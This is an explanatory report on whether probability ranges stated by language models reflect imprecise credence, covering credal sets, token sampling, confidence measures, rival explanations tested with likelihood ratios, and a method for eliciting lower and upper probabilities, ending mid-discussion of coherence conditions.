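# Do Probability Ranges and Hedges from Language Models Show Imprecise Credence?

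## Imprecise credence, and how a language model states its confidence

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a restaurant that opened this month will still be open in three years, and it answers that the chance is "somewhere between 30 and 60 percent". A person who gave that answer might mean that no single figure captures their opinion, a state that philosophers call imprecise credence. They might also have 45 percent in mind and give a range out of caution or politeness. It is harder to tell what a language model's range means, because the model learned to write from human text, which is full of ranges.

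It can be unclear whether a language model gave a range at all. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness* quotes a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. According to the card, a Claude model put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20 percent under various prompts. The model may have given that range in a single reply, or it may have given single figures, such as 15 in one reply and 20 in another, which Anthropic's staff then summarized as a range. Only the first would be a reported range, meaning a pair of probabilities that the model itself states for one proposition.

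### One number or a set of them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which philosophers usually write as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the classical Bayesian view, a rational person has one such number for every proposition they can consider. These numbers form a probability function, which means that none is below 0, a certain proposition gets 1, and the credence that one of two mutually exclusive propositions is true is the sum of the credences in each. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, contrasts the chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is a red picture card, which is 6 in 52, with the chance of snow in London on a given New Year's Day. There is no obvious way to work out the chance of snow, and perhaps no number comes to mind, though most people would still think snow more likely then than at midsummer.

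Imprecise probabilists model the attitude to the snow with a set *P* of probability functions, the credal set. The lower probability of a proposition *X* is the smallest value that the functions in the set give it, and the upper probability is the largest (strictly the infimum and the supremum, since a set can come as close as one likes to a value without reaching it):

$$\underline{P}(X)=\inf\{p(X):p\in P\},\qquad \overline{P}(X)=\sup\{p(X):p\in P\}$$

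The width is the upper probability minus the lower. If the model in the example had an imprecise credence that matched its words, the restaurant's survival would have a lower probability of 0.3, an upper probability of 0.6 and a width of 0.3. Each function's probabilities for survival and closure add up to 1, so the range for closure would run from 0.4 to 0.7. Some theorists define the two bounds by the prices at which an agent would buy or sell a bet.

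Mahtani's rule is that whatever is true of every function in such a set is true of the agent. If every function gives survival at least 0.3, the agent's credence is at least 0.3. But some functions put survival at 0.35 and others at 0.55, so there is no answer to whether the agent thinks survival is likelier than heads on a fair coin. The bounds also leave out information that the set contains. If every function gives a second restaurant exactly 0.1 more than the first, their ranges, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7, overlap, yet the agent definitely thinks the second is more likely to survive. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats the bounds as summaries and the set of functions as the belief.

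The usual case for all this machinery is a pair of coins. One coin is certainly fair. About the other an agent knows nothing. The agent has no more reason to expect heads than tails from either coin, so an agent who must name one number will name 0.5 both times. A credal set separates the cases, and it can also represent partial knowledge of the bias:

| What the agent knows about the coin | Single credence in heads | Credal set's range for heads | Width |
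|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | 0 |
| Its chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Nothing about its bias | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

Indifference based on good evidence and plain ignorance get the same value in the column of single credences. The encyclopedia distinguishes them by subtracting the lower probabilities of heads and tails from 1. If a lower probability measures how far the evidence supports a claim, the remainder measures how far the evidence supports neither heads nor tails. For the fair coin, the remainder is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. For the coin with a chance between 0.2 and 0.8, it is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6, the same as the width of the range. For an agent with one precise probability, it is always 0.

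Defenders of single numbers reply that ignorance shows up as low resilience, meaning that new evidence moves the credence a lot. If an agent treats every possible bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, its credence in heads is 0.5, and one toss that lands heads raises it to 2/3. Had the agent first seen 100 tosses with 50 heads, one more head would raise its credence only from 0.5 to about 0.505. This is a good reply as far as learning goes, but it does not explain why someone might prefer to bet on the fair coin, since the two bets have the same expected value.

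If an agent starts with the full range from 0 to 1, as in the bottom row of the table, and updates each function on new evidence, the range typically stays at 0 to 1, however many tosses the agent watches. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should start with the full range. A range such as 30 to 60 percent does not have this problem.

The encyclopedia distinguishes several ways in which evidence can fall short and so might justify an imprecise credence. Evidence can be sparse, as when the user knows only the restaurant's opening date. It can be unspecific, as when a trade survey establishes only that between 30 and 60 percent of such restaurants last three years. It can also conflict, as when two equally reliable friends in the trade disagree about the owner's prospects. The width of a range therefore doesn't simply measure how little evidence someone has, because two reliable witnesses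 who disagree add evidence but may leave the range as wide as before. James Joyce, a philosopher who holds that a credence should be no sharper than the evidence requires, permits a credence of exactly 0.5 in one case that Mahtani describes. Suppose the coin with a chance between 0.2 and 0.8 came at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner with the opposite bias. The agent still doesn't know the coin's chance of heads, but now has evidence of symmetry.

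John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be compared numerically. From the 1970s, Isaac Levi developed the theory of credal sets, which Bas van Fraassen called "representors". Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did much to popularize the term "imprecise probabilities". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* contrasts Levi's view with one that readers often attribute to the statistician I. J. Good, on which a person has a precise probability in a "black box" but only indirect access to it, and so can report only an interval. Levi insisted on distinguishing this from the case of a person who sees their own state of belief clearly and judges that any single number would be arbitrary. This report uses "imprecise credence" for Levi's case, so a model that had an exact internal probability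 but reported it imprecisely would not qualify.

Some philosophers doubt that imprecise credences are rational. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that they let an agent turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. Roger White objected the same year that learning an apparently irrelevant fact can widen a credence from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Both objections have drawn replies, but a language model could have imprecise credences even if it would be irrational to have them.

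### Ranges for a claim and ranges for a quantity

A model asked how many people live in Bolivia may answer "between 11 and 13 million, with 90 percent confidence". This is a quantity interval, meaning a range for an unknown number at a stated level of confidence. It involves no imprecision in the philosophers' sense, because a single probability distribution can produce it, such as one that puts 5 percent of its probability below 11 million and 5 percent above 13 million. An agent with that distribution has an exact credence in every claim about the population, for example a credence of 0.95 that Bolivia has more than 11 million inhabitants.

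The confusion arises because a chance is itself a quantity, so an agent can give an interval for it. The agent who treats every bias of the unknown coin as equally likely has a 90 percent interval of 0.05 to 0.95 for the coin's chance of heads. Its credence that the next toss lands heads is the average over all possible chances, which is exactly 0.5. If asked about heads, it could still truthfully answer "the chance is anywhere from 5 to 95 percent".

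The answer about the restaurant can also be read in two ways. "Somewhere between 30 and 60 percent" may describe an imprecise credence that the restaurant will survive, or it may describe an interval for the survival rate of similar restaurants, given by an agent whose credence that this one will survive is exactly 0.45.

### How the words of an answer come about

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe how a model generates text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The model in the example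 therefore produces "somewhere between 30 and 60 percent" one token at a time. When the text ends in "between", the next token could be "30", "20", "40" or any other token in the vocabulary. Once "30" has been drawn, the upper figure depends on it. Another run might start from "40" and end at "70", so a reported range is one of many that the same model could have produced.

The person or company running the model can change the lottery. The main control is the temperature *T*, which enters the formula that turns the logits *x* into probabilities:

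$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If "30" has a logit of 2, "40" has a logit of 1, and we ignore all other tokens, the model outputs "30" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. With the same network, that rises to 88 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62 percent at 2. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold *p*, so a threshold near 0 makes nearly every run come out the same. Most people who use a chat interface never see these settings, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that the default temperature differs between providers.

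The logits come from training. Developers first adjust billions of parameters until the network predicts the next token well across a huge amount of internet text. They then usually train the model further on example conversations and human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and the training raises the probability of the kinds of reply they preferred. If those people liked cautious replies, phrases such as "somewhere between" become more frequent, even when the network has learned nothing new about restaurants. This possibility is one of several rival explanations of a reported range.

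### Three measures of a model's confidence

To estimate a model's confidence, researchers have mostly used three kinds of measurement, which Keeling and Street illustrate with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

Stated confidence is the most direct measure of a model's credence. The researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film, and if it answers "75%", takes 0.75 as the credence. Some researchers offer labels instead of numbers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees a question with its own earlier answer and is asked to pick one of ten classes, including "Unlikely" for 0.3 to 0.4 and "Better than even" for 0.5 to 0.6. Each label covers a range, but the researchers set those ranges in advance, so a model that picks "Unlikely" has not reported a range of its own.

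The number a model states also depends partly on chance, because the model samples its digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of keeping the sampled digit and discarding its probability. The remedy is to use the probabilities of all the digits. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the answer starts with "0." and the researchers average over the ten digits that could follow, weighted by probability, counting each digit as the midpoint of its bin. If the digit 3 has probability 0.5, 4 has 0.3 and 6 has 0.2, the result is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.44.

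That spread of digits only superficially resembles a credal set. Each digit has a definite weight, so the spread reduces to a weighted average, 0.44. A credal set can't be averaged this way because its functions have no weights.

Sampling consistency estimates a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, instead of asking the model how confident it is. Suppose a model is asked a hundred times who directed *Fight Club*. If it answers "David Fincher" 95 times, the estimate is about 95 percent. If it gives that answer 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the estimate is about 40 percent. Temperature and top-p settings affect these counts. Keeling and Street suggest setting both to 1 as the least arbitrary choice, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. But they find no account of why the frequency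 of an answer should equal a degree of belief. An agent with a credence of 0.45 that a restaurant will survive, if it had to answer yes or no, could sensibly answer "no" every time, so the frequency of "yes" would be zero despite its credence of 0.45.

The remaining measure takes token probabilities directly from the network. If the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and the model gives the token "True" a probability of 0.75, the researcher takes 0.75 as the credence. For multiple-choice questions, the same method uses the probability of the answer's letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes it in two ways, one of which first removes the probability that the model assigns to tokens that are not answer letters. Suppose "True" has 0.40, "False" has 0.25, and the other 0.35 goes to line breaks and the opening words of longer replies. After the removal,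 "True" has 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. The 0.35 reflects only how the model might begin its reply. It doesn't measure a lack of evidence, as the remainder did for the unknown coin, although both are 1 minus the support for a claim and for its negation. The method is also limited when models write out their reasoning before they answer, because the first token of the reply then doesn't indicate the final answer.

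The underlying problem is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are pieces of text, while a credence concerns a proposition. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that the probability of a whole sentence is highly sensitive to paraphrase and strongly biased by length. "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "The director of Fight Club was David Fincher" state the same fact but would get different probabilities.

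If the three methods all measured one underlying credence, they should roughly agree. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the log-probabilities of a model's answer tokens explained only 4.9 percent of the variance in its stated confidence in the same run. Stated confidence agreed much better with itself: ratings of the same question and answer in two separate runs correlated at 0.63. Something fairly stable produces the stated numbers, then, and it is not just the ease with which the model produced the words of its answer. Nor do researchers agree on which measure is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), some studies found stated confidence better calibrated and others favoured token probabilities or agreement among samples, and the ranking can flip with the way one measures, even for identical answers. (A model is calibrated if, of the claims to which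 it gives 80 percent, about 80 percent are true.)

Even good calibration would not show that a model's stated confidence reports its credence. Fine-tuning can improve calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a method named CalibSFT cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.62 to 9.67 points under a measure that combines sampling with stated scores. But Keeling and Street cite the worry that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, in which case its numbers would be useful but would not report its own credence. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences at all. If they have none, the question of whether their credences are precise does not arise.

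The three measures share a more basic defect as tests of imprecision, because each is designed to return a single number. An agent whose credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 may well answer 45 percent if it must give one percentage for the restaurant question. An agent whose credence is exactly 0.45 would give the same answer. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher has to ask for two numbers or observe how each agent bets and chooses.

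## What a reported range could mean

Asking for two numbers isn't enough to show imprecise credence, because an agent with a precise credence can also answer with two numbers. When a chatbot puts the restaurant's chance of survival at "30 to 60 percent", it may have an imprecise credence. It may have a precise credence but be unsure what that credence is, or where it would settle after more thought. It may have rounded or softened a precise credence for the listener. The range may summarize how the model's answers vary between runs. Or the model may have learned from text or training to give ranges regardless of how imprecise its credence is. More than one of these can be true of the same answer.

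### Five explanations of one answer

*Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) describes an urn for which an imprecise credence looks like the right response. It holds 100 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 70 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. An agent's credence that a ball drawn from the urn is black should be 0.3. For blue, the evidence rules out only credences above 0.7, so philosophers who think that a credence should match the character of the evidence conclude that it should run from 0 to 0.7. If a usually trustworthy friend says that the urn holds between 30 and 60 blue balls, the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.6. If a still more trustworthy friend then convinces the agent that this was a lie, the range widens back to roughly 0 to 0.7. Lyon assumes the matching principle and knows of no argument for or against it.

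People also give ranges when they can't work out the exact answer. Lyon asks the reader to say, within five seconds, how likely it is that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin land heads 425 times. Someone who knows the formula but has no time to apply it will say something like "less than 1 percent", although the formula gives an exact answer, about 3 in 10 million. Similarly, some forecasters say "30 to 60 percent" to mean that their estimate would probably end up in that range if they thought about the question longer. They can mean this and still have an exact credence now. If they think they are equally likely to settle on 0.3 or 0.6, their credence now should be 0.45. If they think 0.3 is four times as likely, it should be 0.36.

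A speaker may also know their exact credence but give a range to avoid sounding like an expert. For example, someone who says a restaurant has a 44.6 percent chance of survival claims more authority than someone who says "thirty to sixty percent." A chatbot could give ranges for the same reason. If so, a user who insists on a single figure should get roughly the same one each time they ask.

A range could summarize variation between runs. A model has no access in one run to its answers in the others, but a company's software can put the question to it twenty times and report the lowest and highest answers. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also draft several estimates in a single run and state their spread.

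A reported range could be a verbal habit, which doesn't require any credence, since a model can give a range just by continuing a pattern common in human text.

These explanations make different predictions about the width of the range:

| Explanation | When evidence grows | When the wording changes | When stakes are attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise credence | Narrows with specific evidence; widens when evidence conflicts or loses its credibility | Stays the same if the new wording means the same | Stays the same on the standard theory |
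| Precise credence plus doubt | Narrows, and also narrows after more thought without new evidence | Widens if the question mentions a longer period of reconsideration | Narrows if the model thinks harder first; a forced bet reveals one number |
| Precise credence, softened | Changes little | Disappears if the user asks for an exact figure | Shrinks if accuracy pays; grows if the speaker fears blame |
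| Summary of runs | Follows the spread of the single answers | Changes if the spread changes | Changes only if the single answers do |
| Verbal habit | Changes only if the description of the evidence resembles text with wider or narrower ranges | Can change a lot between phrasings with the same meaning | Follows the tone of the prompt and need not match any bet |

The column on evidence only partly separates the explanations. People who know little about a subject often give wide ranges, and a model could learn to do the same when the prompt describes little evidence. Lyon's urn has another weakness as a test for models, because the prompt contains the numbers 30 and 60 and a model could copy them. If the urn held 200 balls and a friend said that 60 to 120 were blue, the model would have to calculate the range of 30 to 60 percent.

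Rewording the question is a cleaner test, provided the researcher allows for changes in meaning. For example, if the question asks about closing instead of surviving, the ends of the range should change but its width should not.

Theories of imprecision differ on whether the stakes should affect an interval. Lyon cites Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who rank probability functions by reliability and let the agent's aversion to risk help determine which ones count in a decision. On their theory, the appropriate interval depends partly on what the agent stands to lose. A range that widened when a user mentioned their life savings would therefore fit poorly with the standard theory, but it wouldn't rule out an imprecise credence.

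### A number and its resilience

Forecasters disagree about whether someone with a rough estimate should give a range. Some recommend a single number with a statement of its resilience, meaning how much it would be likely to change with more research, for example "45 percent, but I'd expect to move by about 10 points if I spent an afternoon with the owner's accounts". They argue that a range or a rounded figure loses information. A whole percentage carries about 6.6 bits, while a multiple of ten carries only 3.3. The half that rounding keeps is more useful, because the difference between 20 and 80 percent matters more than the difference between 43 and 47. But a person who has to act today does slightly better, on average, by using the unrounded estimate.

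Critics of precise credences reply that the exact number is arbitrary, since nobody can say why their estimate is 45 percent and not 46. Someone might explain that one theory of restaurants implies 30 percent, another implies 60, and they give each theory half their credence, but a critic can then ask why the weights are exactly equal. Other people defend ranges because listeners understand them quickly. A speaker with a precise credence could use a range for that reason too, so this defence doesn't support imprecision.

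Resilience and width can vary independently, so the recommended format is useful for testing a model. Suppose two equally reliable experts put the restaurant's chances at 30 and 60 percent, and the agent knows that no further evidence will arrive. An agent with an imprecise credence may report the whole range while expecting no revision. An agent with a precise credence, if it uses ranges to forecast its own revisions, should report 45 percent with almost no range. A researcher could describe this situation to a model and ask for both a probability and an expected revision. In ordinary cases, where more evidence is available, the researcher could also supply that evidence and check whether the model's probability changes as much as it predicted.

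### Ranges without exact ends

On the standard model, an imprecise credence has exact bounds, but Lyon thinks that few real credences do. Suppose the urn holds "about 30" black balls and the rest are red or blue. The credence in blue should no longer be exactly 0 to 0.7, because nothing in the evidence makes the upper bound 0.7 rather than 0.69 or 0.72. Much of what people learn from others is similarly inexact, as when a friend says that a man is tall without giving his height. Lyon calls credences based on such evidence vague.

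Lyon models a vague credence as a fuzzy set, in which each probability function has a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of being either in or out. For his credence in rain, he draws a smooth curve, a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 6, that peaks at 0.8 and falls away on both sides. On this curve, 0.69 and 0.70 belong to nearly the same degree. Lyon insists that the curve is not a probability distribution over probabilities, although it looks like one, so it doesn't justify averaging the values into a single credence. He thinks it can be worth stating both a single number to summarize a vague credence's location and an interval to summarize its spread.

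Lyon reports a dispute over whether ranges are worth the added complexity. David Christensen compares a range with the latitudes between which a lake lies, which are useful even though a lake has no exact edge. Patrick Maher would keep single numbers because he thinks they are simpler and likely to be more fruitful. He thinks any range for the probability of intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy would have far less definite boundaries than a lake.

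A model with a vague credence has no exact endpoints to report. It might reasonably answer "30 to 60 percent" in one run and "35 to 55" in the next, and a researcher who demanded identical endpoints would wrongly reject the idea that its credence is imprecise. But the more variation the researcher tolerates, the harder it is to distinguish a vague credence from randomness in how the model samples digits.

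### How much one range counts

Evidence favours one explanation over another to the extent that it was more likely if the first is true. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence given one explanation divided by its probability given the other. Bayes' theorem says that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

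Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a researcher considers only two explanations for a reported range, an imprecise credence and a verbal habit, and gives the imprecise credence a probability of 0.2. A model with an imprecise credence would have a 0.9 probability of answering the restaurant question with a range, and a model with the habit would have a 0.6 probability of doing so. If the model gives a range, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds of an imprecise credence rise from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.375, and its probability rises from 0.2 to only about 0.27.

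Suppose the researcher then supplies specific evidence and the range narrows, and when the researcher discredits that evidence, the range widens again. If this pattern has a probability of 0.6 given an imprecise credence and 0.1 given a habit, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds of an imprecise credence rise to 2.25, which is a probability of about 0.69. This second test raises the probability much more than the first did because a habit would rarely produce this pattern.

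Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the results are independent given each explanation. Asking the model the same question ten times does not provide ten independent results, because a model that gives a range out of habit once will probably do so again. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 ten times, which would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.94, would therefore overstate the evidence.

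The example also leaves out other explanations. Suppose the researcher starts with probabilities of 0.2 for an imprecise credence, 0.2 for a precise credence plus doubt and 0.6 for a habit, and that a range has probability 0.9 under either kind of credence. After the model gives a range, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the second test also favours each kind of credence over a habit by 6 to 1, as it might if the model became less sure of its estimate when the evidence collapsed. The probability of a habit then falls to 0.14, and the other two rise to 0.43 each. The researcher has good reason to reject the habit, but the tests don't help to distinguish an imprecise credence from a precise one.

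Researchers could estimate some of these likelihoods instead of guessing them. If a prompt says that 45 of the urn's 100 balls are blue, an agent should have a credence of exactly 0.45 that the next ball is blue, so a range would be out of place. The rate at which a model gives a range anyway is an estimate of how often it gives ranges out of habit. This estimate may be too low for questions about restaurants, since people seldom give ranges when they know the exact proportion.

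### Mimicry and chance

When we use likelihoods of this kind, we assume that a model has credences that its words can reveal. Keeling and Street make three claims about this assumption, one each about meaning, existence and evidence.

They argue that scientists who say a model is 75 percent confident usually mean it literally. In their view, the statement isn't shorthand for token probabilities, because scientists attribute confidence in claims, such as who directed a film, and not just in which token comes next. It also isn't shorthand for a useful figure extracted from the model, because researchers say they want models that are honest about their own states.

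Keeling and Street consider whether models have credences by asking whether credences best explain what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated environment through text commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the environment would explain this ability, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. Keeling and Street also argue that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them.

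They don't use a model's reports as evidence that it has credences, because models learn to mimic human language through a process unlike the one behind human speech. A model might say "I'm 75 percent sure" whether or not it had any degree of belief. In terms of the example above, they suspect the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The suspicion is reasonable for a single report without controls, but it doesn't follow that every set of reports has a ratio of 1. People also learn to talk about confidence from other people, and their reports are informative because the words they choose depend on how sure they are. The test for a model is whether its numbers change appropriately with the evidence in situations where human text contains no ready answer. Keeling and Street also allow that reports may count as evidence in the right circumstances.

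Keeling and Street's other argument is that, because sampling is random, even a model with a credence of exactly 0.95 would report it correctly only by luck. They conclude that reports can't indicate credences directly, where "directly" means that a model has a credence of *c* if and only if it reports *c*.

That is a demanding standard. Bathroom scales whose readings vary by a kilogram also fail it, yet one reading is still informative about a person's weight. Keeling and Street accept that many reports together could be informative. If a model reported 93 to 97 percent confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* in nearly all of 100 runs, with 95 the most common answer, one could plausibly infer a credence of about 0.95. They suspect that people behave similarly. Lowering the temperature to near 0 would not help much, because the model would state the same figure almost every time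 and that figure could still be unrelated to its credence.

Chance affects a reported range in more places than it affects a single figure. It influences whether the model gives a range at all, then the lower number, then the upper one. Suppose four runs on the restaurant question produce 30 to 60, 40 to 70, 20 to 50 and 35 to 55 percent. A researcher who wants one range could take the values that all four contain, the average endpoints, or everything from the lowest endpoint to the highest:

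| Way of combining the four runs | Range (percent) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Values that all four ranges contain | 40 to 50 | 0.10 |
| Average endpoints | 31.25 to 58.75 | 0.275 |
| Lowest to highest endpoint | 20 to 70 | 0.50 |

The choice of method changes the width fivefold, and no argument so far favours one method. But the ranges in the individual runs are 30, 30, 30 and 20 points wide, so in this example chance mostly moves the range up or down. The average width within a run is a better starting point for studying imprecision than the span from the lowest to the highest number across runs, which would produce a range even if the model gave a single, slightly different number each time.

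Hedges cause a related problem for researchers who infer credences from token probabilities. Keeling and Street imagine a model that, asked whether Fincher directed the film, gives "Yes" a probability of 70 percent and "probably" 12 percent. Adding the two would treat a qualified answer as a full one, but discarding "probably" would ignore a word that expresses an attitude to the claim. "Probably" itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious rule for combining that degree with the word's 12 percent probability.

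### Inner states and patterns of behaviour

Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. They think scientists who say that credences give insight into a model's processing must have this view in mind. On this view, a model's credence is imprecise if the mental state itself has no exact value.

A network's internal values are all exact numbers, but its states could still represent a range of probabilities. For example, it could store an exact lower probability and an exact upper one. Its state might also make it prefer a bet on the restaurant to a 25 percent lottery, and a 65 percent lottery to the bet, with no preference between the bet and lotteries with odds in between. Keeling and Street say that the simplest way to allow both humans and models to have credences is functionalism, the idea that a mental state is defined by what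 it does. A functionalist would call the network's state an imprecise credence if it did what such a credence does in a person.

Interpretationists define belief by behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman's definition that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that this lets very simple creatures have beliefs and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. The obvious worry is that the definition is too broad, since a thermometer's behaviour is easy to predict by supposing that it believes the room is warm. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett reply that a system has beliefs only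 if attributing them explains it better than describing it as a physical object or an artifact does.

One reason to look at behaviour is practical. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs in a model's internals are too fragile to give researchers the results they need.

For an interpretationist, a reported range is one more piece of behaviour to predict, along with bets and other choices. A model's credence is imprecise if a set of probabilities predicts all this behaviour better than any single number does. It is not imprecise merely because many single numbers predict the behaviour equally well. Suppose a model has paid 30 cents for a bet on the restaurant that would return a dollar, has refused to pay 60 cents for it, and has done nothing else. Every credence from 0.3 to 0.6 fits. If the researcher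 then offers bets at prices in between and the model always takes one side, the range of credences that fit narrows, and it was wide only because the researcher had too little data. If the model instead keeps turning down both sides at every price from 35 to 55 cents, no precise credence explains its refusals, unless the model dislikes betting.

The two views also treat mimicry differently. Someone who thinks credences are inner states can say that a perfect imitator of an uncertain person has no credence. An interpretationist can't easily say this, because on their view a model has an imprecise credence if its bets, choices and answers all fit one. On this view, a verbal habit affects the model's phrases but not its choices. Researchers who hold either view therefore need to compare ranges with choices, but only an interpretationist would treat a complete match as enough to show that the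 model has an imprecise credence.

Wilder warns in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so attributing beliefs is useless without a standard for how a rational believer acts. This problem is especially serious for credal sets. If an agent's credence ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent may choose any option that some function in the set recommends, almost no choice conflicts with the hypothesis that it has that credal set. The researcher therefore has to fix a decision rule in advance and then check whether the set predicts new choices better than a single number with some random error. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicts the most capable models' answers and choices well, which gives the single-number hypothesis an early advantage.

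In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that the probabilities stated by a next-word predictor are bound to be incoherent, so a bettor could guarantee it a loss. If he is right, no single probability function fits a model's statements perfectly, but that doesn't make its credences imprecise. Suppose a model gives the restaurant a 45 percent chance of surviving and, in a separate conversation, a 70 percent chance of closing. No function in a credal set could produce both figures, because they add up to 115 percent and each function's probabilities for survival and closure add up to 100. A researcher who converted the 70 into a 30 percent chance of survival, and then reported a range of 30 to 45 percent, would have mistaken inconsistency for imprecision.

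What a range means also depends on what holds the credence. Wilder's candidates include the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, and the model with a whole conversation as context. If each conversation has its own credence, twenty runs with answers scattered from 30 to 60 percent may reflect twenty different exact credences, and a range that summarizes them describes how credences vary across conversations. If only the underlying model has a credence, the same scatter is either noise in its reports or a sign that no single number captures its opinion.

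## Asking a model for lower and upper probabilities

The most direct test for an imprecise credence is to ask a model for both ends of the range. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, turned this into a procedure and tried it on models from OpenAI and Google. They wanted a better warning that an answer may be wrong, and they list three situations in which a single stated confidence is a poor warning. Stated confidence often fails to separate questions with several right answers from questions with only one. When a prompt contains more worked examples, models make fewer mistakes but state about as much uncertainty as before. And when a model picks an answer and then rates the options, the ratings often fail to explain the pick. Yang and colleagues suspect that the single-number format is at fault, because it hides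 the difference between indifference and ignorance, as it did for the two coins.

### The prompt and the check

The researcher first needs a list of candidate answers. Multiple-choice questions come with one. For an open question, the researcher prompts the model to list all the possible correct answers under different reasonable readings of the question. If a user asks who played the Joker in the Batman film, the list might contain Jack Nicholson (1989) and Heath Ledger (2008).

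The main prompt then asks for a lower and an upper probability for each candidate. It defines the lower probability as "the smallest probability you consider plausible" that the answer is correct, and the upper probability as "the largest probability you consider defensible". It also states that the lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1. If a reply breaks this rule, software resends the prompt until one passes. The software scores each answer by the width of its range, and the whole question by 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities.

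Giving a range when the prompt demands one is not evidence of imprecise credence. Models with imprecise credences, precise credences or no credences at all would all comply, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Any evidence has to come from the width of the ranges and how it varies across questions.

The prompt's definitions also fit more than one kind of agent. An agent whose credence in Ledger is exactly 0.6 could answer "0.4 to 0.8", meaning that a sensible person might hold any credence in that range. Also, "plausible" is not quite the same standard as "defensible". Suppose an agent finds probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 plausible and probabilities from 0.3 to 0.9 defensible. For "the answer is Ledger", it would report its smallest plausible probability and its largest defensible one, 0.4 to 0.9. For "the answer isn't Ledger", it would report 0.2 to 0.7, which is equivalent to 0.3 to 0.8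 for Ledger. If both reports come from one credal set, they should match after this conversion, so a researcher could ask about a claim and its negation to test whether the model applies a single standard.

The rule about the sum assumes that exactly one candidate is right, although the procedure is partly meant to handle ambiguous questions. A model could reasonably give both Ledger and Nicholson a lower probability of 0.9, since each is correct on one reading. The software would reject that reply, and the model would have to lower its numbers to pass, which raises the score for the question. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues interpret a candidate's probability as the chance that a sampled answer will be that candidate. The rule is correct under that interpretation, but the prompt asks how likely each answer is to be correct.

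### Ranges that fit together

When exactly one of several answers is right, the range for one answer limits the ranges for the others. Write *l* for an answer's lower probability and *u* for its upper probability. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, give three conditions for a coherent set of ranges:

$$\sum_i l_i\le 1\le \sum_i u_i,\qquad l_i\ge 1-\sum_{h\neq i}u_h,\qquad u_i\le 1-\sum_{h\neq i}l_h$$

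The condition on the sums prevents a sure loss. Suppose an agent will pay up to its lower probability, in dollars, for a bet that returns $1 if an answer is right. If its lower probabilities are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, it will buy both bets for $1.10 and get back $1.00. If instead its upper probabilities are 0.30 and 0.50 and it sells the bets at those prices, it will collect $0.80 and pay out $1.00.

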